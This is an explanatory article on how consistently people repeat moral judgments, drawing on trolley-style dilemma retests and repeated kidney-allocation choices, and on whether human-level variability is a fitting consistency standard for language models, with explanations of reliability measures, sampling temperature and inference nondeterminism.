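# How consistently people repeat their moral judgments, and whether that is a fair standard for AI models

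## What does it mean to answer the same moral question consistently?

Psychologists use the term *test-retest reliability* for how consistently a person answers the same questions on two occasions. On moral questions, it shows how settled people's judgments are, and researchers now also study it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One common test question involves a runaway trolley heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. A survey participant who answers on Monday that the bystander should divert the trolley, then reads the same story a week later and answers that the bystander should not, has judged the same case inconsistently.

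A language model can do the same thing within a minute, answering "divert" the first time it is given the trolley story and "do not divert" when given the identical text again. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) documents such cases in four models released in 2024 and early 2025, which answered each dilemma 100 times under fixed settings. For dilemmas that set many people against few, the choice changed at least once across the 100 runs in 57 of 192 combinations of model and test condition.

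People already ask models for moral advice, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) note in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. A more ambitious use would make the model a *stand-in*, meaning that people use its verdicts in place of human reflection. For example, a hospital committee might ask a model what the members would conclude after a month of careful thought, instead of spending the month on it. Anyone relying on such a model would expect settled answers, and would be alarmed to get a different one when asking again. People are the obvious comparison because the model would replace their reflection. The comparison suggests a standard called the *human-level bar*, under which a model should vary no more than people do when researchers retest them.

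People expect some consistency from each other's moral judgments. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) contrast moral judgments with tastes. Nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and not immoral the next, with no good reason for the change, looks inconsistent. Studies they review found that the public sees leaders who abandon a moral stance as hypocritical and ineffective. The expectation also has a logical basis, since two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. A person who gives both has made at least one mistake, and often nobody can tell which.

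Inconsistent answers also create a practical problem. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) imagine a health district that asks its doctors whether to spread resources equally across hospitals or to treat as many patients as possible. One doctor chooses equality, then chooses the other policy the next day, though nothing relevant has changed. The district still doesn't know which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either.

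A *reasoned change* is a change of judgment prompted by a new argument, new information or further thought. If the trolley participant spent the week reading moral philosophy and came to a different view, the second answer may be the better one. A retest score alone doesn't show whether a change was reasoned.

### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, separates two properties that people tend to blur when they talk about consistency. A test is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same answers, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Someone who ticks "should not" on every question without reading any of them gives perfectly reliable answers, but those answers don't measure their moral judgment.

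Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model psychometrics* that psychologists usually assume a person's traits hold fairly steady, so they treat an unreliable score as evidence of a problem with the questionnaire. With a language model, an unreliable score could come from the questionnaire or from the model itself, because the model's output is partly random and sensitive to context.

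In an experiment at Google DeepMind, a model's moral verdicts became more reliable with no sign that they became more valid. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model on moral dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments that it rated as better when acting as judge. They then gave it ambiguous moral scenarios, presenting the two options in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. Such a figure is called a *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change when wording, order or instructions change but the moral facts do not. Over the same training, the model's accuracy at picking the correct moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. That drop is small, and interpreting fables is a rather narrow test of moral judgment.

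Unlike fables, which come with an agreed moral, most contested moral questions have no answer key, so validity needs some other standard. For a stand-in, the natural standard is reflection. *Actual reflection* is what people conclude with the time, knowledge and patience they have. *Idealized reflection* is the judgment a person or group would reach with fuller information, more time and fewer errors of reasoning, though philosophers disagree about which improvements to include. A stand-in is valid to the extent that its verdicts match idealized reflection, which nobody can observe directly. Reliability is much easier to measure, which is a good part of its appeal.

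### Four ways to count

Researchers measure reliability in several ways, and the resulting percentages are easy to confuse.

The *retest correlation*, written *r*, compares people's scores on the first occasion with their scores on the second. It equals 1 when the two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when the first set doesn't help predict the second. Psychometricians often treat values above 0.70 as adequate, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe as only a convention. A correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, which they can do while changing their opinions. If everyone starts between 1 and 5 on a seven-point scale from 1, "definitely should do it", to 7, "definitely should not do it", and then moves up by exactly two points, the correlation is 1. Yet everyone who began at 3 has gone from leaning "should" to leaning "should not". Conversely,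 if all the participants move at random between 6 and 7, the correlation is near 0 although nobody has changed sides.

A *reversal* is a change from one side of the question to the other, and it comes closest to what most people mean by contradicting oneself. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count one whenever a rating crosses the scale's midpoint of 4, labeled "Neither". A move from 3 to 5 counts as much as a move from 1 to 7. A move from 1 to 4 does not count, because they treat changes onto and off the midpoint separately.

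When a respondent answers the same question many times, Boerstler and colleagues measure *response stability*, the share of those answers that match the respondent's most frequent one. Their participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Someone who picked the same patient on eight of ten occasions was 80% stable. With two options, the score can't fall below 50%, because one option must get at least half the choices. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of models' moral reasoning about healthcare, uses nearly the same measure under the name "modal-response frequency". But its questions have five or seven possible answers, and the minimum score on a five-point question is 20%. A score of 70% on one of those questions is therefore not comparable to 70% on a two-way choice.

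Finally, the *self-disagreement rate* is the chance that two of a respondent's answers to the same question differ. It fits the opening example best because that example has only two answers.

On a two-way choice, simple formulas connect the last two measures. Suppose a respondent answers "divert" with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier answers. Over many repeats, the most frequent answer will be whichever has the higher probability, so:

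expected stability = the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*

Two answers can differ in two ways. "Divert" followed by "do not divert" has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse order has the same probability. Adding them gives:

self-disagreement rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Now let *p* be 0.86. Stability is 86%, so the respondent departs from their usual choice 14% of the time. Self-disagreement, the chance that two of their answers differ, is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. This is higher than 14% because stability compares each answer with the respondent's usual choice, whereas in a pair either answer might be the unusual one.

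| Probability of the more frequent answer | Response stability | Self-disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 42% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 32% |
| 0.86 | 86% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 2% |

The value of 0.86 is realistic because participants in the kidney study averaged 86.4% stability on one contested pair of patients. An average over many people doesn't convert as neatly, because the formulas describe a single respondent with a fixed *p*. The formulas also describe long-run stability, and with few repeats both people and models look more stable than they are. For example, someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have a long-run stability of 50%, but their expected score over ten answers is about 62%, because ten tosses rarely split evenly.

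Stability also sets an upper limit on validity. If the trolley question has one right answer, a respondent with *p* = 0.86 gives it either 86% or 14% of the time, and the repeated answers don't show which.

Measures that share a name can differ, which can mislead readers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report a "self-disagreement" figure, but they ran each question three times and counted every case in which the three verdicts were not all the same. For a choice between two verdicts, that rate is 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 times the two-answer rate. With *p* = 0.86, it would be 36%.

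### Why a model can answer an identical prompt differently

A model's answer can change when someone submits an identical prompt again. Most of this *run-to-run variability* is there by design. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that at each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A token with a 70% probability is drawn in about seven runs out of ten.

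A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favors the top-scoring token. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before converting it to a probability, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the divided scores, so the top-scoring token is drawn less often. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens whose original scores stay fixed. The top-scoring token is drawn 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

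A model that answers the trolley question with a single token might pick "divert" with probability 0.86 at a temperature of 1, in which case two runs would disagree 24% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give "divert" a probability of about 0.97, and disagreement falls to 5%. At 2, the probability is about 0.71 and disagreement rises to 41%. Whoever sets the temperature can therefore make the model look far steadier or far more erratic than a person without changing anything it has learned. A figure for a model's run-to-run variability means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

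Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the software samples those tokens too. Each token affects the ones after it, so two runs that differ by one word early on can end in opposite verdicts. One run may even include a consideration that is missing from the other. No new fact or argument has reached the model between the runs, and the difference may be only the accumulated effect of random sampling over a longer text, even if it looks a little like a person rethinking the problem.

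At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. A model that gives "divert" a probability of 51% and "do not divert" 49% will therefore, in principle, answer "divert" on every run and score 100% for stability. The score does not show that the question may be a *close case*, one where the considerations a respondent weighs nearly balance.

In practice, even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how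 this kind of noise affects token probabilities across several models and chips. The effect was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, which suggests that verdicts on close cases are the most affected.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers in its documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. According to Anthropic, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) also list temperature among the settings that can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. Researchers who retest the two Opus models therefore measure how much their answers vary at the default temperature.

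## How often do people reverse their judgments about moral dilemmas within a few weeks?

People who judge the same moral dilemma twice, a week apart, switch sides about one time in seven. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong estimated this rate in a study designed to measure how stable moral judgments are. They used *sacrificial dilemmas*, stories like the trolley case in which a character can save several people by causing someone else's death.

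They recruited 461 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 288 completed two sessions 6 to 8 days apart and passed a check that they were reading the instructions. About 95% of them were British nationals. Each participant read six dilemmas, in the same order both times, and used the seven-point scale to rate whether the character should act. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so that fewer participants would recognize the stories. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the full texts of the dilemmas.

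| Dilemma | What the character could do | Retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise so that a shark attacks one swimmer instead of five | .62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Push a switch that sends poisonous gas toward one worker instead of five | .55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a railroad car heading for five people | .72 | 48% | 10% |
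| Transplant | Kill a patient during routine surgery so that the organs can save five others | .61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | Kill one fellow hostage so that the rest can escape | .66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people in hiding | .74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | | .66 | 49% | 14% |

Nearly half of the ratings changed, by about two points on average. Besides the 14% of ratings that reversed, about 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, "Neither", and roughly a quarter changed in strength but stayed on the same side. Only 45% of those same-side changes were toward the extreme, so participants were not simply becoming more certain.

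Because those midpoint moves don't count as reversals, people look a little more consistent than they would if they had to choose a side. Of the pairs in which the participant took a side both times, at least 15% were reversals.

Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed their judgment, a third reversed once, and about a fifth reversed two or more times. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma, about 41% would never have reversed. The actual figure is close to that, so a small group of erratic people can't have produced most of the reversals.

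### Why the correlation and the reversal rate disagree

The transplant dilemma had the lowest reversal rate of the six but the second-lowest retest correlation. The two measures can give different results because a correlation depends on how much people differ from one another. Most people probably reject killing a patient for organs, and 70% of ratings on that dilemma did not change at all. When nearly everyone gives a similar answer, there are few lasting differences between people for a correlation to measure, and a handful of large changes can lower it. The reversals on this dilemma were large, averaging 4.55 points on a scale where the largest possible change is 6.

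As a simplified example, suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and eight of them reverse their answers, four in each direction. If the group is evenly split, the correlation between the two sessions is .84. If 90 of the 100 say no in each session, the correlation is .56, even though the same number of people reversed.

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, also found a retest correlation of .66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication, but the two correlations measure different quantities. In the earlier study, 122 adults gave yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas, then answered again at least eight days later. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers into one score and correlated the scores between the two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation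 for each of their six dilemmas and averaged the results.

An averaged score can hide reversals. Someone who approves of the sacrifice in two dilemmas in the first session, and in two different ones in the second, has reversed four judgments but gets the same score. Averaging also cancels out random variation, so a score based on several dilemmas usually has a higher retest correlation than the single answers behind it. The .66 correlation for averaged scores therefore probably means that answers to single dilemmas were less stable than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. Part of that difference could come from the format, since a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a seven-point rating.

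The two teams drew different conclusions from their matching numbers. Helzer and colleagues asked whether people keep their relative standing on *utilitarianism*, here meaning willingness to endorse harming one person to save more. They concluded that judgments on that dimension are "robustly consistent". Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong worried that judgments about single cases are too unstable to support moral theories. Both could be right, because a person can be reliably more utilitarian than others and still be unreliable about any particular dilemma. A hospital committee that consults a stand-in about one decision needs a reliable verdict on that decision, so the reversal rate is the more relevant human figure.

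### Did people reverse for a reason?

Some participants may have reversed their ratings because they had thought of something new during the week. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days, and 241 gave usable answers. These people were slightly more consistent between the second and third sessions (average correlation .74, 12% of ratings reversed) than between the first and second (.67 and 14%). Because both comparisons use the same 241 people, the improvement did not come from less consistent participants dropping out. The participants may have remembered their earlier answers, or their views may have settled.

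The researchers expected a reasoned change to last, but most of the changes did not seem to. Participants who had reversed their judgment on a dilemma between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third, which would return them to their original judgment.

Random variation around an unchanging view would produce the same pattern. Suppose a participant answers "should" with a fixed probability *p* in each session. The chance of reversing between the first two sessions is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance of reversing both times is *p*²(1 − *p*) for "should", "should not", "should", plus *p*(1 − *p*)² for the opposite sequence, which adds up to *p*(1 − *p*), or half as much. So whatever *p* is, someone who has just reversed has a 50% chance of reversing again. If *p* is 0.92, which gives roughly the observed reversal rate, someone who has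 just given the same answer twice has about a 9% chance of reversing next time.

People near indifference would also keep changing their answers, reversing about half the time in each interval, while people with firm views hardly ever would. A study that pooled the two groups would find that past reversals predict future ones. The persistence test is therefore good evidence against lasting changes of mind as the main cause of reversals, but it doesn't show that people were ignoring reasons. Some may have found the dilemma close and weighed the same considerations slightly differently each time. Rehren also raises the possibility that people changed their minds for a reason, thought further and changed back.

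The reversals were large enough to suggest that mild indifference isn't the usual explanation. Someone near the midpoint might move from 3 to 5, a change of two points, but the average reversal was 3.56 points. The ratings alone can't rule out close cases, though, because a person who feels strongly pulled in both directions could still give a firm answer each time.

Rehren's thesis also compares each participant's two changes on a dilemma, which helps to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. The slope was −0.39, meaning that each point of movement in one interval went with about 0.4 points of movement in the opposite direction in the other.

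To interpret that number, suppose each rating is a fixed view plus fresh random noise, with noise *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ in the three sessions. The two changes are then *e*₂ − *e*₁ and *e*₃ − *e*₂. Because *e*₂ raises one change and lowers the other, the changes tend to have opposite signs. If the noise has variance σ² in every session, the changes have a covariance of −σ² and a variance of 2σ² each, which makes the slope −0.5. Now let the underlying view also shift for good between sessions, with variance τ² and no connection between one shift and the next:

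slope = −σ² / (2σ² + τ²)

If all the change were lasting, σ² and the slope would both be 0. A slope of −0.39 implies that temporary variation accounts for about 78% of the variance in rating changes and lasting change for about 22%. This is a rough estimate, since the model doesn't account for the limits of the rating scale and assumes that all sessions are equally noisy. A change can also last two weeks without being reasoned. Still, a minority of the changes could be real changes of mind, which are easy to miss when looking only at the odds of repeated reversals.

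Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also checked whether reflective people changed their ratings more often. In the third session, participants completed one questionnaire about openness to opposing evidence and another about enjoying mental effort. They also tried puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. None of the three scores predicted which ratings would change. People who enjoyed mental effort reversed their judgments very slightly more often, and people who did well on the puzzles very slightly less often. The questionnaire about mental effort was rather unreliable in this sample.

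These null results are weak evidence, because it isn't obvious whether reflective people should be expected to change their judgments more or less often on a retest. They may be more willing to reconsider, but they may also have thought about such cases before and formed firmer views.

Participants' own accounts gave little evidence that reasoning caused the reversals. About 16% reported changing their mind on at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. These participants made about 19% of the reversals, only slightly more than their share of the sample. The proportion of reversals that came from thought or discussion may be even lower, since the researchers did not ask which dilemma people had reconsidered. But people are often poor judges of why their opinions change, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, and some may have reconsidered without noticing.

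Rehren concedes in the thesis that the persistence and open-mindedness tests could have confirmed that people changed their judgments for reasons, but can't rule it out. A better experiment would be to give people arguments against some of their judgments between sessions, then check whether those judgments changed more than the others.

### Are sacrificial dilemmas unusually unstable?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their results with earlier retests of moral questionnaires and interviews. Although philosophers designed the dilemmas to be difficult, responses to them were not unusually inconsistent. The lowest correlation cited in the comparison is .44, for the Moral Judgment Interview, which scores how sophisticated a person's moral reasoning is. A shorter written measure from the same research tradition had a correlation of .72.

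The best comparison comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Graham and colleagues retested 123 students after about a month, and Curry and colleagues did the same with 137 people whose average age was 53. Hatemi and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 127 people three times over several years, and Rehren used their data to calculate how often people reversed their answers to individual statements.

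| Moral foundation | Correlation, Graham and colleagues | Correlation, Curry and colleagues | Reversals over 1 year | Reversals over 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | .71 | .51 | 10% | 13% |
| Fairness | .68 | .46 | 14% | 16% |
| Loyalty | .69 | .62 | 14% | 13% |
| Authority | .71 | .59 | 11% | 17% |
| Purity | .82 | .75 | 15% | 20% |

The same questionnaire, repeated after nearly the same delay, gave a retest correlation for fairness of .68 in one sample and .46 in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap in samples of this size. Retest correlations depend partly on who takes the test, so there is no single human correlation to use as a standard for AI models.

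Other measures give similar correlations. Curry and colleagues also retested a questionnaire about cooperation and found correlations from .66 for fairness to .87 for family duties. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, asked 307 Americans how much moral concern they owed to various people, animals and plants, and found a correlation of .61 after five weeks. Like those of Helzer and colleagues, these correlations are based on scores that combine several answers, so they probably make people look more consistent than answers to single questions would.

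Reversal rates are similar across very different delays. People reversed on 13% to 20% of the questionnaire statements over two and a half years, and on 8% to 20% of the dilemmas over a single week. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but if views drifted steadily, two and a half years should have produced far more reversals than a week. *Moralized Rationality*, which retested a scale measuring whether people see reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter, also found no drop in consistency with a longer delay. The correlation was .75 after two months and .79 after four. Much of the inconsistency in these studies seems to come from variation between one sitting and the next, which would appear however soon people were retested.

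Views do drift over longer periods, particularly in young adults. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* followed students through four years of college and reported correlations of .52 and .53 for two aspects of their moral decision-making. These are latent correlations, which statisticians estimate after trying to remove measurement error, so survey noise is unlikely to explain the lower values.

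People may also be more consistent about their own moral convictions than about hypothetical dilemmas involving strangers. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that the more people saw an attitude as moral, the more stable it was. The effect held after they controlled for how certain people were and how important they considered the topic, although its strength varied by topic. The 14% figure could therefore overstate how often people reverse their judgments on moral questions they care about.

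Few studies in this field retest their participants. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research using one popular set of dilemmas, lists 67 studies with more than 16,000 participants in total, only one of which measured stability over time. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviews measures of life-and-death moral decisions. It includes seven studies of the Defining Issues Test, a long-established measure of moral reasoning, but lists a test-retest analysis for only one of them.

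Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not sample professional ethicists, whose judgments might come closer to idealized reflection. They suspect that ethicists would not be much more consistent, because other researchers have found that morally irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases, influence philosophers too. This evidence is indirect, so ethicists' reversal rate could still be well below 14%.

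### How much of this is measurement error?

A skeptic could attribute these reversals to *measurement error* rather than unstable moral views. Measurement error is the difference between what a person thinks and the answer the researcher records. Participants in an online survey may click carelessly, misread the scale or treat an outlandish story as a game. If they faced the same choice in real life, they might judge it the same way every week.

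How a trait is measured can affect how stable it appears. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* combines data on 358 measures of people's appetite for risk. Behavioral measures were considerably less stable over time than measures that asked people how willing they were to take risks or how often they took them. At least some of that difference must come from the measures, since people's underlying appetite for risk is supposed to be the same whichever measure is used.

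Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded participants who failed the attention checks, but a person can pass a check and still answer the next question carelessly. Rehren notes that the other teams whose data he used seem not to have had similar safeguards. The transplant dilemma gives a rough idea of how many reversals carelessness could explain. Few people are likely to be torn over whether a surgeon should kill a patient for organs, yet 8% of ratings reversed, often by a wide margin. If all of those reversals were slips, and people slipped equally often on the other dilemmas, slips would account for more than half of the average reversal rate but less than half of the 20% rate on the gas dilemma.

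Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's main reply is that how much error is tolerable depends on how the answers will be used. They point out that a centimeter's error doesn't matter much when building a garden shed, but it does when building a spaceship. By the usual convention of .70, an average correlation of .66 is close to adequate, and its margin of error includes .70. But some psychologists use a single sacrificial dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not. About one in seven of the researchers' participants would get a different label a week later, whether because of an unstable view or a careless click, and the researchers consider that unacceptable.

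That reply works for deciding whether to trust a survey answer, but less well for setting a human-level standard for AI models. If part of the 14% is survey error, people's actual views are steadier than the figure suggests, and a model allowed to reverse 14% of its judgments would be held to a lower standard of consistency than people meet.

Two or three answers per person aren't enough to tell how much of the 14% is error. A participant who answers "should", then "should not", then "should" might have a firm view and have made one mistake, or might be answering almost at random. Telling these apart takes many more answers from the same person, which Boerstler and colleagues collected in their kidney-allocation studies.

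## What happens when people face the same moral choice many times?

People who repeatedly judge the same pair of kidney patients are almost perfectly consistent when one patient is the clear choice, and noticeably less consistent when the choice is contested. Boerstler and colleagues found this by asking participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Most described randomly generated patients, but six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize.

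They did this twice. The first study was small, with 19 people in the analysis and four facts about each patient. The second had 52 people and five facts, and it showed each repeated pair twice per session, so one person could answer the same question 20 times. These are four of the six repeated pairs from the second study:

| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | Answers favoring A | Average response stability |
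|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 20 years of life gained, 2 elderly dependents, 5 years waiting, 30 work hours a week, normal weight | 5 years gained, no dependents, 3 years waiting, 40 work hours, overweight | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Contested 1 | 25 years gained, 2 dependents, 5 years waiting, 10 work hours, normal weight | 20 years gained, 1 dependent, 7 years waiting, 30 work hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
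| Contested 2 | 10 years gained, 1 dependent, 5 years waiting, 20 work hours, underweight | 20 years gained, no dependents, 3 years waiting, 40 work hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 5 years gained, no dependents, 7 years waiting, 20 work hours, normal weight | 10 years gained, 2 dependents, 3 years waiting, 30 work hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The other two lopsided pairs had stability scores of 99.4% and 99.6%. Only one pair in the first study divided participants substantially, 59% to 41%, and its stability score was 89.7%.

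Participants varied widely around these averages. On the contested pairs, some chose the same patient every time and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Wrong clicks can explain only a small part of the 12% to 14% of answers that departed from a person's usual choice on contested pairs. If participants often clicked the wrong button, they would have done so on the lopsided pairs too, but at most 1% of answers there departed from the usual choice. Participants also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

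Skimming is harder to rule out as an explanation for differing choices. Someone who reads only one line about the lopsided pair will probably still choose patient A, who is ahead on almost everything. But on Contested 2, a participant who notices life expectancy on Monday and waiting time on Tuesday will choose different patients without changing their mind about anything.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They analyzed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs of patients again appeared twice per session. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

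Fewer repeats inflate stability scores, so the shorter study probably overstates its participants' stability a little. Someone guessing at random would score about 66% over six answers, the number given in three sessions, but about 59% over 20 answers.

### Why close cases produce most of the reversals

Both teams analyzed the choices with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard way of turning a series of two-way choices into scores. The model gives each feature a weight, which represents how much that feature matters to a particular participant. Multiplying each of a patient's features by its weight and adding up the results gives the patient's score:

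score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + ...

If *d* is patient A's score minus patient B's, the probability that the participant chooses A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

When the scores are equal, *d* is 0 and each patient has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 2 points gives patient A an 88% chance, and a lead of 5 points gives more than 99%. Researchers estimate a participant's weights by finding the ones that make the participant's actual choices most probable.

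One way to interpret the formula is that a random disturbance raises or lowers *d* each time the participant answers, and the participant chooses A if the result is above zero. The disturbance could be a passing mood or a detail the participant happened to notice. Its typical size is the same for every pair, but it can change the answer only if it is big enough to cancel the difference between the scores. This is more likely in close cases, where the difference is small.

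Take an imaginary participant who cares about three things. Each year of life gained is worth 0.2 points, each dependent 1 point and each year of waiting 0.3 points. In Contested 2, patient A scores (10 × 0.2) + (1 × 1) + (5 × 0.3) = 4.5. Patient B scores (20 × 0.2) + 0 + (3 × 0.3) = 4.9. The same arithmetic for two other pairs from the study gives:

| Pair | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Chance of making the usual choice | Chance that two answers differ |
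|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 7.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| Contested 1 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 80% | 32% |
| Contested 2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 60% | 48% |

The participant's values and the amount of noise are the same in all three rows, but two answers about Contested 2 are more than 60 times as likely to differ as two answers about the lopsided pair. Real participants averaged 86% on Contested 2 because the choice isn't close for everyone. Someone who cares almost entirely about years of life will choose patient B nearly every time.

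How often people reverse their judgments therefore depends on the questions as well as the people. People who would almost never reverse themselves in a survey of lopsided pairs would do so often in a survey of close cases. The 14% average for sacrificial dilemmas could likewise have been much higher or lower with a different set of dilemmas.

### What went with unstable answers

If this account is right, participants should change their answers most often on pairs where their own weights give the two options similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found this pattern. On the contested pairs, the correlation between the stability of people's answers and the difference in scores was .43.

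That test is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. When someone keeps switching their answer to a pair, the two estimated scores move together, which makes the pair look close. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating weights only from the other questions, and they still found that people were less stable on pairs that were close for them.

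Their method has a different weakness, because the Bradley-Terry model gives small weights to anyone who answers erratically in general, which makes every pair look close for that person. Boerstler and colleagues had avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since each team avoided the other's main problem and both found the same relationship, the close-case explanation is fairly well supported. However, neither team experimentally changed the difficulty of a pair to see whether people's answers became more or less stable.

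People who took more features into account were also less stable. Keswani and colleagues measured this with *entropy*, which is 0 for someone who decides on a single feature and about 0.69 for someone who gives two features equal importance. In their analysis, going from one feature to two equally important ones was associated with a drop in stability of about 8 percentage points, holding difficulty and response time constant. This makes sense because a person who looks only at waiting time never has to weigh it against anything else. So the most consistent participants weren't necessarily the most thoughtful.

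The number of features on which two patients differed did not explain much about how stable judgments were, and conflict between the features seems to matter more. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the lopsided pair and all three contested pairs differed on all five features, but stability was 99% on the lopsided pair and 86% to 88% on the contested ones. In the larger study, participants were most stable on pairs that differed on all eight features, with seven favoring one patient and one favoring the other. They were less stable on pairs that differed on only four features, with two favoring each patient.

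Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistency either. On Contested 2, participants took an average of 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice and 13.7 seconds when they departed from it. The other two contested pairs showed the same pattern. Across all the repeated pairs, stability was 93.1% overall and 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly lower stability among people who took longer.

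The simplest explanation is that hard choices make people both slower and less consistent. Slow answers also aren't always careful ones, since a participant may have looked away to read a text message. These correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether more time would make any given person more consistent.

### Do people change the rule they use?

Reversals can come from random variation in how people apply fixed weights, or from changes in the weights themselves. For example, a participant might put waiting time first in one session and dependents first in the next. Both teams checked for such changes by working out a decision rule from each session's answers and comparing the rules across sessions.

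Boerstler and colleagues fitted a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision trees, to each person's choices in each session. They then used it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million in the second study. Predictions from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs.

Some of that disagreement comes from the method, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover anyone's rule exactly. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly: give the kidney to whoever has waited longer, or if they are tied, to whoever has more dependents, and so on down the list. Even then, the rules inferred from two sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

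Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that real participants changed their rules, but the simulated people never made a mistake. A real person who had a fixed rule and made occasional mistakes would also fall below 88.6%, because the mistakes would affect the 60 answers the researchers used to reconstruct the rule. The gap therefore reflects both mistakes and real change, and a fairer comparison would have had the simulated people make some mistakes too.

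Rules from two different participants agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than rules from the same participant's separate sessions. This comparison makes people look less consistent with themselves than they are. The researchers used all of each person's sessions to compare different people, but only one session at a time to compare a person with themselves, and rules based on less data contain more error.

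The larger study offers a better test, because steady noise should not make sessions that are further apart agree less. After correcting for chance agreement, Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between a person's rules declined as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

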